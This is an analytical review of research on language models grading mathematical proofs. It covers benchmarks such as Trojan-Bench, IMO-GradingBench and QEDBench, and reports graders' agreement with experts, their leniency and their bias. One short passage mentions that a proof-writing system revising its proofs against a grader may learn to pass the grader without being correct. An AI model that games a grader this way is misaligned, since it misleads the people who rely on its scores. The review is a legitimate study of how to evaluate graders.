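A grader can also pick the best of several attempts. To test this, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. Each grader then picked the proof it rated highest for each problem. ProofGrader's picks had an average expert score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for an o3 grader that could only mark proofs correct or incorrect. Always picking the proof that the experts rated highest would have given 4.62.

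The correct/incorrect grader does badly partly because it can't rank proofs that receive the same verdict. If it rejects all 16, it can't tell a proof worth 5 points from one worth nothing. But ProofGrader also had five runs and a marking scheme, so the gap between 2.48 and 4.14 doesn't measure the value of the 0–7 scale alone. ProofGrader beat two methods in which o3 compared proofs in pairs, including one that compared every proof with every other, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 proofs. ProofGrader needs 80 gradings.

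Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues repeated the test on the same proofs with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, averaging 32 judgments per proof. The proofs picked using the 0–7 scale still had higher expert scores than those picked using yes-or-no verdicts, but the scale had no consistent advantage at finding a correct proof. One likely reason is that the average of 32 yes-or-no verdicts is itself a graded score that can break most ties. Adding a reference solution or a marking scheme didn't help either model choose, and Qwen did worse with both. These comparisons rest on only 29 problems, of which just 14 had any proof that scored 6 or more, so a different choice on a single problem changes the success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

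## Trojan-Bench: grading proofs with errors planted in them

To build Trojan-Bench, the test set in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues put errors into correct solutions, so they knew in advance what a grader should find. For ProofBench, by contrast, experts had to find out what was wrong with proofs written by language models.

Planting errors also gives a better spread of grades than natural attempts do, because errors can be chosen to produce a proof that earns a 3 or a 5. So many of the AI solutions on MathArena earned a 0 that Mahdavi and colleagues kept only about one in seven of the zeros for their RefGrader dataset. Trojan-Bench uses the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, on which the models in *Proof or Bluff?* scored very low.

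### Building a flawed proof backwards

Ospanov and colleagues started from MathArena's reference solution and marking scheme for each problem. They picked a target grade at random, worked out which points the solution would have to lose, and altered the matching parts of the proof. When a foundational step is wrong, the proof usually loses points for later steps too, because they depend on it.

Problem 1 is to prove that, for any positive integers $k$ and $d$, there is an $N$ such that for every odd $n > N$, all the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are greater than $d$. The reference solution takes $N = 2^{k-1}(d+1)$, finds a formula for each digit, and shows that the digits in positions 0 to $k-1$ all exceed $d$. It also states that there are no other digits to check, because $n^k < (2n)^k$. The flawed version omits only that statement. The marking scheme gives one point for a suitable $N$,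 but only if the proof shows that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits, so the flawed version is worth 6 out of 7.

A grader with the marking scheme can check for the remark, but one without the scheme has to detect that something is missing and estimate how many marks to deduct.

The finished set has 48 solutions with 71 planted errors, including 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 12 conceptual errors. The expert score is the consensus of two experts rather than the target grade. Both experts graded with the reference solution and marking scheme on screen. Before they discussed their disagreements, their grades were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point for 85%, and the QWK between them was 0.76.

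The experts' QWK of 0.76 looks too low beside their other figures. Their Pearson correlation was 0.89, their RMSE was 1.09, and neither expert was noticeably more generous. The AI graders' results imply that the consensus grades have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If each expert's grades were spread about as widely, their QWK would be close to 0.89. The 0.76 may be an average of separate QWKs for the six problems, which would tend to be lower than a single QWK calculated over all 48 solutions. The AI graders' QWKs fit the single calculation, so the AI graders may be further behind the experts than a comparison with 0.76 suggests.

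### Graders with both kinds of material and with neither

Each grader scored the solutions 16 times with the reference solution and marking scheme, and 16 times with neither. The table gives the QWK with the expert score for 11 graders, both for an average single run and for a majority vote over all 16 runs.

| Grader | Both, one run | Both, majority | Neither, one run | Neither, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
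| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
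| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The best results came from a third method, which rounds the mean of the 16 scores to a whole number. With this method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.69 when given both kinds of material, and GPT-5 mini reached 0.53 when given neither. No grader reached 0.70, the minimum for automated scoring that Ospanov and colleagues take from educational testing. A shortfall of 0.01 is not meaningful with 48 solutions, but most of the graders fell well short.

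Some models scored much lower without hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a majority-vote QWK of 0.65 in the table, but only 0.29 when it had to answer without reasoning first.

The number of models tested is unclear. Ospanov and colleagues report 20, but their list has 16, four of which appear twice in different configurations. Their main comparison covers 14 configurations, while the detailed results have 18 rows for graders given both kinds of material and 13 for graders given neither. Averages over "all models" therefore depend on which set they cover.

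The extra material made most graders more generous. GPT-5's majority vote was 0.98 points too high on average with both kinds of material and 0.56 too low with neither. Across the 14 configurations, the average bias was +1.48 with the material and −0.51 without it. (One appendix describes the change the other way round, as leniency in the absence of a marking scheme, but it has reversed the sign of the bias.)

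On ProofBench, by contrast, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high with no context and was almost unbiased with both kinds of context. The difference is probably due to where the flawed proofs came from. A proof with planted errors follows the reference solution closely, so a grader that compares the two finds that nearly every step matches. Ma and colleagues had noticed that ProofGrader overscored false proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme, and Trojan-Bench consists largely of such proofs.

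### Why the extra material hurt some graders

Four graders in the table agreed better with the experts when they had neither kind of material: GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.5-27B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-8B. On ProofBench, by contrast, a marking scheme reduced the error of all six models in the main test.

The clearest cases come from Problem 6, which is about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle. The reference solution links people to segments of the circle, then applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone in one group with a different member of another. One flawed solution links people to single cupcakes instead, a wrong definition that invalidates the rest of the argument, and the experts gave it a 0. With neither kind of material, GPT-5 mini rejected the proof because of this definition and gave it 0.75 on average. With both, it again flagged the definition as wrong but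 gave partial credit for the later steps, averaging 5.62. On a flawed solution to the same problem, Kimi-K2.5 went from an average of 0.69 to full marks, 7, in all 16 runs.

Ospanov and colleagues think that a marking scheme encourages a weak grader to judge each item separately, so an early error no longer counts against the steps that depend on it. They think stronger models carry the consequences of an error from one item to the next. The items also name the tools of a correct proof, such as Hall's theorem, so a flawed proof that mentions the same tools appears to satisfy them. A grader that has just read that an item is worth 3 points may also deduct only a little when it should give nothing.

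The six worked examples fit this explanation, but they are the cases with the largest gaps, and no experiment tested the three mechanisms separately. Dividing the models by size is also doubtful, since Ospanov and colleagues count Kimi-K2.5 among the smaller ones although it has about a trillion parameters. The effect can also vary within one model. In a separate test with hidden reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-27B did better with the extra material (0.36) than without it (−0.11). The results do show that a marking scheme can make a grader worse on proofs that resemble the reference solution, but it is less clear which models this affects.

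### Sixteen runs and three prompts

Majority voting helped a little. With both kinds of material, the 13 configurations with detailed results in both conditions averaged a QWK of 0.40 for a single run and 0.42 for a majority vote. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gained 0.06 or 0.07, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 gained nothing. In the detailed results, the rounded mean did slightly better than voting, at 0.43, although Ospanov and colleagues report the opposite.

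This was a weak test of voting because the randomness was set close to zero, so the 16 runs were often identical. Gemini 3 Pro's runs all agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions. Its bias was +1.35 in a single run and +1.38 after the vote, so voting mostly reproduced the same generous grades.

Four of the models also graded with three prompts, all of which included the reference solution and marking scheme. With MathArena's prompt, which the main comparison used, the model gives points and a reason for every item in the scheme. With the ProofGrader prompt, it gives a total, an assessment and a list of errors. The third prompt comes from ProofAutoGrader, a grader for IMO problems, and includes a general scale that describes only the scores 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table shows the QWK after a majority vote over 16 runs.

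| Grader | MathArena prompt | ProofGrader prompt | ProofAutoGrader prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Changing the prompt made almost no difference to Kimi-K2.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already too harsh, became harsher with the ProofAutoGrader prompt and lost about 0.1. Qwen3.5-27B gained about 0.1 when it no longer had to fill in points item by item, which suggests that separate items may mislead it. But Kimi-K2.5 did not benefit from the same change, even though the marking scheme had inflated its scores more than Qwen3.5-27B's.

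### MABGrader

Because a vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes on every run, Ospanov and colleagues built MABGrader, which makes the model argue for grades it would not have chosen. It works as follows:

1. For each grade from 0 to 7, the model writes the best defence it can of giving the proof that grade.
2. The same model, now working from a judge prompt, rates how fair each defence is on a scale from 1 to 5. The program converts the rating to a reward between 0 and 1.
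3. Once every defence has one rating, a rule chooses which to rate next. This continues until there are 16 ratings in total.
4. The program returns the grade with the best-rated defence.

The rule in step 3 comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. At round $t$, it picks the grade $g$ with the highest value of

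$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_g$ is the average reward for that grade so far, $N_g$ is the number of ratings it has had, and $c$ is 0.25. The second term is a bonus for grades with few ratings. Suppose one defence gets a 5 in the first pass, another gets a 4 and the rest do badly. If the leader keeps getting 5s, the rule selects it for three more ratings before returning to the runner-up.

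MABGrader worked as intended when Gemini 3 Pro graded the cupcake problem. It gave a flawed proof a 0, as the experts had, while a majority vote gave the same proof a 6. The defence of the 0 was that applying a valid theorem to the wrong graph earns nothing. The defence of a 6 had to rely on the claim that the solver had silently corrected the definition later, but the proof contains no such correction.

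The next table compares MABGrader with a majority vote using the ProofGrader prompt.

| Grader | Majority vote, QWK | MABGrader, QWK | Majority vote, bias | MABGrader, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |

Ospanov and colleagues summarise this as a 26.4% improvement in QWK over ProofGrader, which is the average of the four percentage gains in the table (0%, 29.6%, 37.0% and 39.0%). The average QWK rises from 0.45 to 0.55, a gain of about 23%. The baseline uses only ProofGrader's prompt, so neither figure is a comparison with ProofGrader itself, which runs on o3.

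The three models that improved had all been giving grades that were much too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had not, and it gained nothing. Part of the benefit therefore comes from lower scores, as with the strict prompt on ProofBench. Lower scores don't explain all of it, because Gemini 3 Pro's Pearson correlation with the experts also rose, from 0.52 to 0.63, and subtracting the same amount from every grade would not have changed the correlation.

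Some of MABGrader's strictness may come from how it breaks ties. In one solution to Problem 5, Gemini 3 Pro dismissed an algebraic error as a typo and gave the proof a 7 on all 16 runs. Under MABGrader, the defences of 7 and of 5 both got full marks from the judge prompt, and the program chose the lower grade, which matched the experts. The paper is inconsistent about the rule: ties are broken at random in its description of the method, but the lowest grade wins in its account of this case. If the lowest grade does win, every tie pushes the score down, which helps on a test where most graders are too generous.

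A further test with Qwen3.5-27B measured the effect of the bandit rule separately from that of the defences. Rating each defence once and taking the best gave a QWK of 0.40. Rating each five times gave 0.56, and the bandit rule gave 0.57. The rule therefore mainly saves ratings, since it needed 16 instead of 40. MABGrader still takes more computation than the vote, because the model must write eight defences before the 16 ratings. Ospanov and colleagues also chose the value of $c$ using DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results on the same 48 solutions, which could slightly inflate the method's scores. The method also requires a reference solution and marking scheme.

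### Planted errors and natural ones

The sample is small, with 48 solutions to six problems. At this size, the standard error of a correlation near 0.65 is about 0.08, and it is probably larger here because solutions to the same problem resemble each other. Gaps of 0.2 or more between graders are likely to be real, but the order of the top four in the first table could easily change with another set of problems. As on ProofBench, some graders may also have memorized the official solutions, which were public before several of the models were released.

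Planted errors seem harder to grade than natural ones. With hidden reasoning off and both kinds of material in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B had a QWK of 0.80 on ProofBench and 0.36 on Trojan-Bench. Its RMSE also rose from 1.81 to 2.98, so the lower QWK is not only due to how widely the grades are spread. A low score on Trojan-Bench is therefore a poor estimate of how well a grader would do on ordinary AI proofs. It better reflects how well the grader can find a small flaw in a proof otherwise copied from a good one.

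Other kinds of planted error would test other weaknesses. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) plants errors in proofs written in a formal language. Some are single small edits, but others are comments that justify a false step, or long, sophisticated-looking proofs that don't work.

Planting an error of exactly the right size is also difficult. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write another 200 flawed solutions to problems from four competitions, criticising and revising each one until it seemed to deserve its target grade. When experts graded 50 of them, 67% received the target grade and 83% came within a point of it. Using the target grades as an answer key would therefore count some correct grades as mistakes.

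The machine-made solutions were still useful for training. Training on them raised the QWK of the small model Qwen3.5-9B on Trojan-Bench from 0.02 to 0.35. Part of that gain came from training on other flawed solutions to the same six problems; without those, its QWK reached only 0.23. The training also helped with natural errors. On ProofBench, the model's QWK rose from 0.70 to 0.79 and its bias fell from +1.11 to +0.15.

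## IMO-ProofBench: agreement on a model's average and on a single proof

ProofAutoGrader, which Google DeepMind published in November 2025, is good at estimating a model's average score but poor at scoring single proofs. A grader like this can help a developer compare language models, but it is less useful to a student who needs the right score on one proof.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built ProofAutoGrader to score answers to IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad problems unrelated to ProofBench. Half of the problems are basic, and the advanced half consists of 18 new problems, six altered problems from the 2024 IMO and six problems from the 2025 USAMO. ProofAutoGrader is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that contains the problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines for that problem and the solution to grade. It must check every step and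 then choose one of four scores: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for minor errors, 1 for substantial progress mentioned in the guidelines, and 0 for anything less. The experts had similar guidelines but could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

### Why averages agree so well

Experts graded 14 models' answers to all 60 problems. The models' average scores from the experts and from ProofAutoGrader had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Luong and colleagues also compared the averages of 170 internal systems on the advanced problems and found a correlation of 0.87.

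An invented example shows how little these figures reveal about single proofs. Suppose one model writes six proofs.

| Proof | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert score | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Grader score | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |

The grader misgrades every proof, two of them by 6 points, and its average is still exactly right because the errors cancel. Real errors rarely cancel exactly, but if they are independent, averaging over 30 problems divides the typical error by √30, or about 5.5.

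A bias doesn't shrink in this way, but it may not matter for a ranking. If the grader's average is a point too high for every model, the order of the models and the correlation stay the same. A bias that differs between models can change both. On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own proofs much more generously than o3's, and a difference of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar models. Four of the 14 systems in the IMO-ProofBench comparison run on Gemini models.

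The bias can also change when a system revises its proofs to satisfy a grader, since it may learn to write proofs that score well without being correct. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which used ProofAutoGrader for most of its results, recommends treating a gap between ProofAutoGrader's scores and human scores as a possible sign of this.

The correlation also depends on how much the models differ in ability. If the grader's averages rise point for point with the experts' and its errors are unrelated to ability, then

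$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\nu^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models' expert averages and $\nu$ is the typical error in the grader's averages. On the basic problems, the models' expert averages ran from 12% to 89% of the available marks, with a standard deviation of 23.4 percentage points. On the advanced problems they ran from 3% to 66%, with a standard deviation of 16.5. Putting these into the formula with the reported correlations gives an error of 6.8 percentage points on the basic problems and 6.5 on the advanced ones. ProofAutoGrader was therefore about equally accurate on both sets, and the correlation was higher on the basic problems because the models were further apart.

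Much of the spread in scores on the advanced problems comes from one system, a version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. It scored 65.7%, and the next best system, another version of Deep Think, scored 37.6%. With the same grading error, the expected correlation would be about 0.84 without the top system and 0.76 without the top two. A developer choosing between models of similar strength should therefore expect a correlation below 0.93. The correlation of 0.87 for the internal systems could reflect a narrower spread in scores rather than worse grading, since a standard deviation of 11.5 points among those systems would be enough to explain it.

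An error of 6.5 percentage points in a model's average is about 0.46 points per proof on the 0–7 scale. If the errors on the 30 proofs were independent, the typical error on one proof would be 2.5 points. This rough calculation shows that a correlation of 0.93 between averages is compatible with quite poor grading of single proofs.

### ProofAutoGrader on single proofs

Luong and colleagues sorted all 840 solutions into four categories (correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect), once by the expert score and once by ProofAutoGrader's score. The most common disagreements were between incorrect and partial. ProofAutoGrader gives those categories 0 and 1, so confusing them barely changes a model's average. The confusion matters more to anyone who wants to know whether a failed attempt contained a useful idea.

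Other errors were much larger. In one basic problem, the solver had to prove an inequality about four positive numbers $x, y, z, t$, given that $2(x+y+z+t) \ge xyzt$. The solution correctly noted that $x+y+z+t \ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$ and concluded that $8\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \ge xyzt$. This doesn't follow, because both inequalities only give lower bounds on the sum and don't show which bound is larger. The expert gave the solution a 0, while ProofAutoGrader accepted the step. In a geometry problem, the solver used an unexpected method and left a necessary condition out of a lemma. The expert gave the solution a 6 because the condition was easy to supply and the rest of the proof was complete. ProofAutoGrader gave it a 0 because the lemma was false as stated.

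Luong and colleagues say that ProofAutoGrader tends to score too high, although it can be too harsh on unusual solutions. They used expert grades for all their main results on proofs, and they recommend that people also check ProofAutoGrader's work when an individual grade has to be right.

They also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to the advanced problems with expert scores, for testing graders one proof at a time. A human score of 7 counts as correct, 4 to 6 as almost correct, 1 to 3 as partial, and 0 as incorrect. The four categories are roughly equal in size, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. In the original test, the graders saw only the problem and the solution. OpenAI's o3 chose the right category most often, 54.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The MAE was 20.2% of the scale for o3 and 30.2% for Gemini, or about 1.4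 and 2.1 points out of 7. Even a grader that always chose the right category would have an MAE of 3.9%, because it could give only four of the eight possible scores.

Luong and colleagues give two reasons why these results look so much worse than ProofAutoGrader's correlations: the correlations use averages over 30 problems, and ProofAutoGrader sees a reference solution and guidelines. A later test suggests that averaging matters more. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran ProofAutoGrader on all of IMO-GradingBench. Even with the reference solutions and guidelines, it chose the right category for only 56.1% of the proofs, with an MAE of 17.8% of the scale, or about 1.2 points. The improvement over Gemini's 44.3% may not be due to the extra material alone, since the two tests were separate and may have used different underlying models.

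Zhang and colleagues then used a system that rewrites its own code to try to improve the grader. After 200 rounds, the best grader it produced had an accuracy of 60.1% and an MAE of 17.5% on the full benchmark. The benchmark includes the proofs used in the search, so the gain on new proofs could be smaller.

### Newer graders on IMO-GradingBench

Newer models have mostly been tested on an easier task, judging whether a proof passes or fails. In 2026, Grayzel used inexpensive models to grade the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, and ran the two expensive models on only 200 of them. He gave the graders the reference solution but not the marking scheme. The table gives the share of pass/fail verdicts that matched the human ones. It also gives the bias in points, which he measured on 400 proofs.

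| Grader | 200 proofs | 1,000 proofs | Kappa on 1,000 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 84.2% | 0.67 | +0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 87.3% | 0.72 | −0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 80.1% | 0.60 | +0.51 |

The sample of 200 proofs is too small to rank the top four models. GPT-OSS-120B led on it but fell behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full set, and repeated runs of one model on the same 200 proofs typically differed by about two percentage points. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On ProofBench, the three inexpensive models ranked in the opposite order, with a kappa of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.61 for DeepSeek.

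DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best of the three at pass/fail verdicts on the full set but also had the largest bias. On proofs like these, it would put a model's average about 11 percentage points too low. A grader can therefore be a good choice for judging single proofs and a poor one for reporting average scores, or the reverse.

Some of the remaining disagreements come from the four-score scale. When a proof passed only if all three inexpensive models passed it, 45 proofs passed that the humans had failed, and 32 of those had a human score of 4 or 5. A grader that would give a proof a 5 has to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 grade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier scores. It agreed with the humans on 22 and with the three models on 18, so many of these proofs seem hard to judge.

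Grading is harder without a reference solution. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third set of olympiad proofs, with no reference solution or marking scheme. On the first two sets, a proof counted as correct only if its human score was 7. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a grader that rejects every proof scores 50%. The results ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

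By the same measure, Grayzel's three inexpensive models get between 84% and 86% on IMO-GradingBench. He suggests that a weaker grader has less to work out itself when it is given a reference solution, which would explain why his inexpensive models did about as well as the expensive ones. The two studies also used different pass marks and mostly different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reference solution.

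The smaller models in the study by Naik and colleagues did worse mostly because they accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty argument and approved it, or supplied a missing step themselves and gave the solver credit for it. One of the study's prompts makes use of this tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any repairs. No single prompt caught every error, so Naik and colleagues combined 12 calls using eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight calls did. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%.

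### Correct or incorrect: the Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus, from June 2025, marks proofs only as correct or incorrect, which makes grading simpler for both experts and models. Dekoninck and colleagues tested AI graders on 292 of the proofs, 36% of them correct, and later added GPT-5 to the comparison. The table shows how often each grader matched the human verdict in a single run and by a majority vote over five runs.

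| Grader | One run | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Rejecting every proof would score 64%, which is higher than GPT-4.1's score. GPT-5 agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other (90.4%), and Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs at a human level. The comparison is reasonable but imprecise, because GPT-5's figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points and the experts' figure comes from all the proofs with two verdicts rather than from these 292. For much of the project, the experts saw a list of possible problems with each proof written by o4-mini, but o4-mini's agreement with them did not change noticeably after they began to see these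 lists.

Reference solutions made little difference here. With them, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini's fell by 2.7 points and o3's rose by 2.8, all within the margin of error. Reference solutions helped more on ProofBench, probably because graders there had to award partial credit.

OPC-R1-8B is a small model that Dekoninck and colleagues trained on 1,733 proofs from the corpus, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. Training raised its single-run accuracy by 13 points, and with five votes it matched Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training and test proofs came from different problems but from the same kinds of competition and the same models. On 560 proofs from the undergraduate Putnam competition, it scored 75.0% in a single run, compared with 72.1% before training and 83.8% for o4-mini. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that the trained model scored 82.0% on the Open Proof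 Corpus and 64.6% on a new set of proofs with human verdicts.

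## QEDBench: two rubrics and a pass mark for university proofs

The choice of pass mark affects how often a grader and an expert agree on which proofs pass. *QEDBENCH*, which Gonzalez and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, applies a pass mark to university-level proofs.

QEDBench has 272 problems in ten fields, taken from textbooks and PhD qualifying exams and then reworded. Five models attempted every problem: DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, and two from OpenAI, GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research. Forty-eight experts, all with at least PhD-level coursework in mathematics or theoretical computer science, spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. They gave each proof one of six possible scores. Where possible, two experts graded each proof independently and a third settled any disagreement.

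| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous |
| 0.9 | Sound reasoning, with a missing edge case or a thin explanation |
| 0.75 | A small error that doesn't spread |
| 0.5 | Several small errors, or one that damages later steps |
| 0.25 | A serious error near the start, or little understanding |
| 0 | Wrong, or a proof of something else |

A proof passes if it scores 0.9 or more.

Seven models then graded the same proofs. Each grader received the proof and a rubric for the problem, but no reference solution, and had to return one of the six scores with no other text. It explained the score only in a second call. The published prompt has no place for the problem, so the grader would have had to infer it from the rubric or the proof.

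### How a pass mark changes agreement

In the first section's example of eight answers, the grader scored the four weak answers one or two points too high and the four good ones correctly. The table applies four pass marks to those scores.

| Pass mark | Expert passes | Grader passes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 75% | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 87.5% | 0.75 |
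| 6 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.0 |

A pass mark of 6 hides the overscoring, as the first section noted. With a pass mark of 3, the grader passes two answers that the expert scored 1 and 2, so agreement is 75% and kappa drops to 0.5. A pass mark of 1 also gives 75% agreement, but only because the grader passes everything, so its verdicts don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Two studies with different pass marks can therefore report very different agreement for equally accurate graders.

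A pass mark can also turn a small difference in scores into a full disagreement. In QEDBench, a proof with a gap in the explanation (0.9) passes and one with a small mathematical error (0.75) fails, but the experts' comments suggest that the two are hard to tell apart. In one algebra problem, Gemini 3.0 Pro used the fact that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged, without saying why. The expert asked for "small improvements" to the writing and more detail in another step, and gave the proof 0.75, a fail. A grader that gave it 0.9, the general scale's score for a gap in the explanation, would count as too lenient, although its score would be only 0.15 higher.

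### Why a matching pass rate is not enough

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and all seven AI graders passed more. The table gives the results with the rubric the experts used. The kappas aren't in the paper but can be calculated from the pass rates and the agreement.

| Grader | Pass rate | Agreement | Leniency rate | Harshness rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3% | 82.7% | 43.0% | 5.2% | 0.57 |
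| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 82.0% | 45.7% | 5.0% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 81.8% | 38.0% | 8.8% | 0.56 |
| Grok 4 | 75.4% | 80.9% | 41.4% | 8.7% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 78.9% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 85.7% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 3.8% | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 0.28 |

Llama 4 Maverick passed three quarters of the proofs that the experts had failed. It agreed with the experts on whether a proof should pass 74.2% of the time, but a rule that passes every proof would reach 67.7%. The problem is even harder to see from exact agreement on the six scores. Llama gave exactly the expert's score to 48.8% of the proofs, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 52.0%, because so many of the proofs deserved a high score.

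The three graders at the bottom of the table normally answer without hidden reasoning, and the prompt required the score first, so they couldn't work through the proof before scoring it. On Trojan-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 graded much worse when it couldn't reason before answering. The same may be true here, so the figures for these three models may partly reflect the prompt.

Gonzalez and colleagues single out DeepSeek-V3 as the grader whose pass rate is closest to the experts', but four other graders agreed with the experts more often. In 1,000 proofs with the same mix of good and bad, experts would pass 677. DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly fail 83 of those and wrongly pass 128 others. Because most of these errors cancel out, its total would be only 45 too high, even though 211 verdicts would be wrong. Gemini 3 Pro would wrongly fail 35 proofs and wrongly pass 139, so its total would be 104 too high,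 but only 174 verdicts would be wrong. A grader that passed 67.7% of the proofs at random would match the experts' pass rate exactly and have a kappa of 0.

Leniency and harshness rates also show what a grader does to a comparison between models. If experts would pass a share $g$ of a model's proofs, and the grader has leniency rate $L$ and harshness rate $H$, the share that the grader passes is

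$$P = g(1-H) + (1-g)L$$

The first term counts the good proofs that the grader accepts, and the second counts the bad proofs it accepts. Experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 45.2% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, a gap of 41 percentage points. If GPT-5.2 Pro made errors at the same rates on both sets, it would pass 84% and 62%, a gap of 22 points. With Llama's error rates, the gap would shrink to about 9 points. Gemini would still rank higher with either grader, but by much less than it did with the experts.

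A grader's passes are less reliable when most of the proofs are bad, even if its error rates stay the same. In QEDBench, experts had failed about 17% of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. On a set where only a quarter of the proofs are good, as on many olympiad benchmarks, a grader with the same error rates would pass more bad proofs than good ones.

### Generous in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

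The bias varies a lot by field. The table shows the experts' average score and the bias of three graders for six of the ten fields, on the scale from 0 to 1. The number of problems in each field can be inferred from the pass rates, and the numbers for all ten fields add up to 272.

| Field | Problems | Expert average | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 11 | 0.57 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.36 |
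| Graph theory | 19 | 0.62 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| Discrete mathematics | 36 | 0.70 | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| Algorithms | 49 | 0.74 | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Complex analysis | 6 | 0.90 | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Differential equations | 24 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

All seven graders were too generous in combinatorics, and five were too harsh in complex analysis. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that combinatorial arguments can look rigorous while containing errors, and that in complex analysis the graders mark proofs down for skipping steps that a specialist would leave out.

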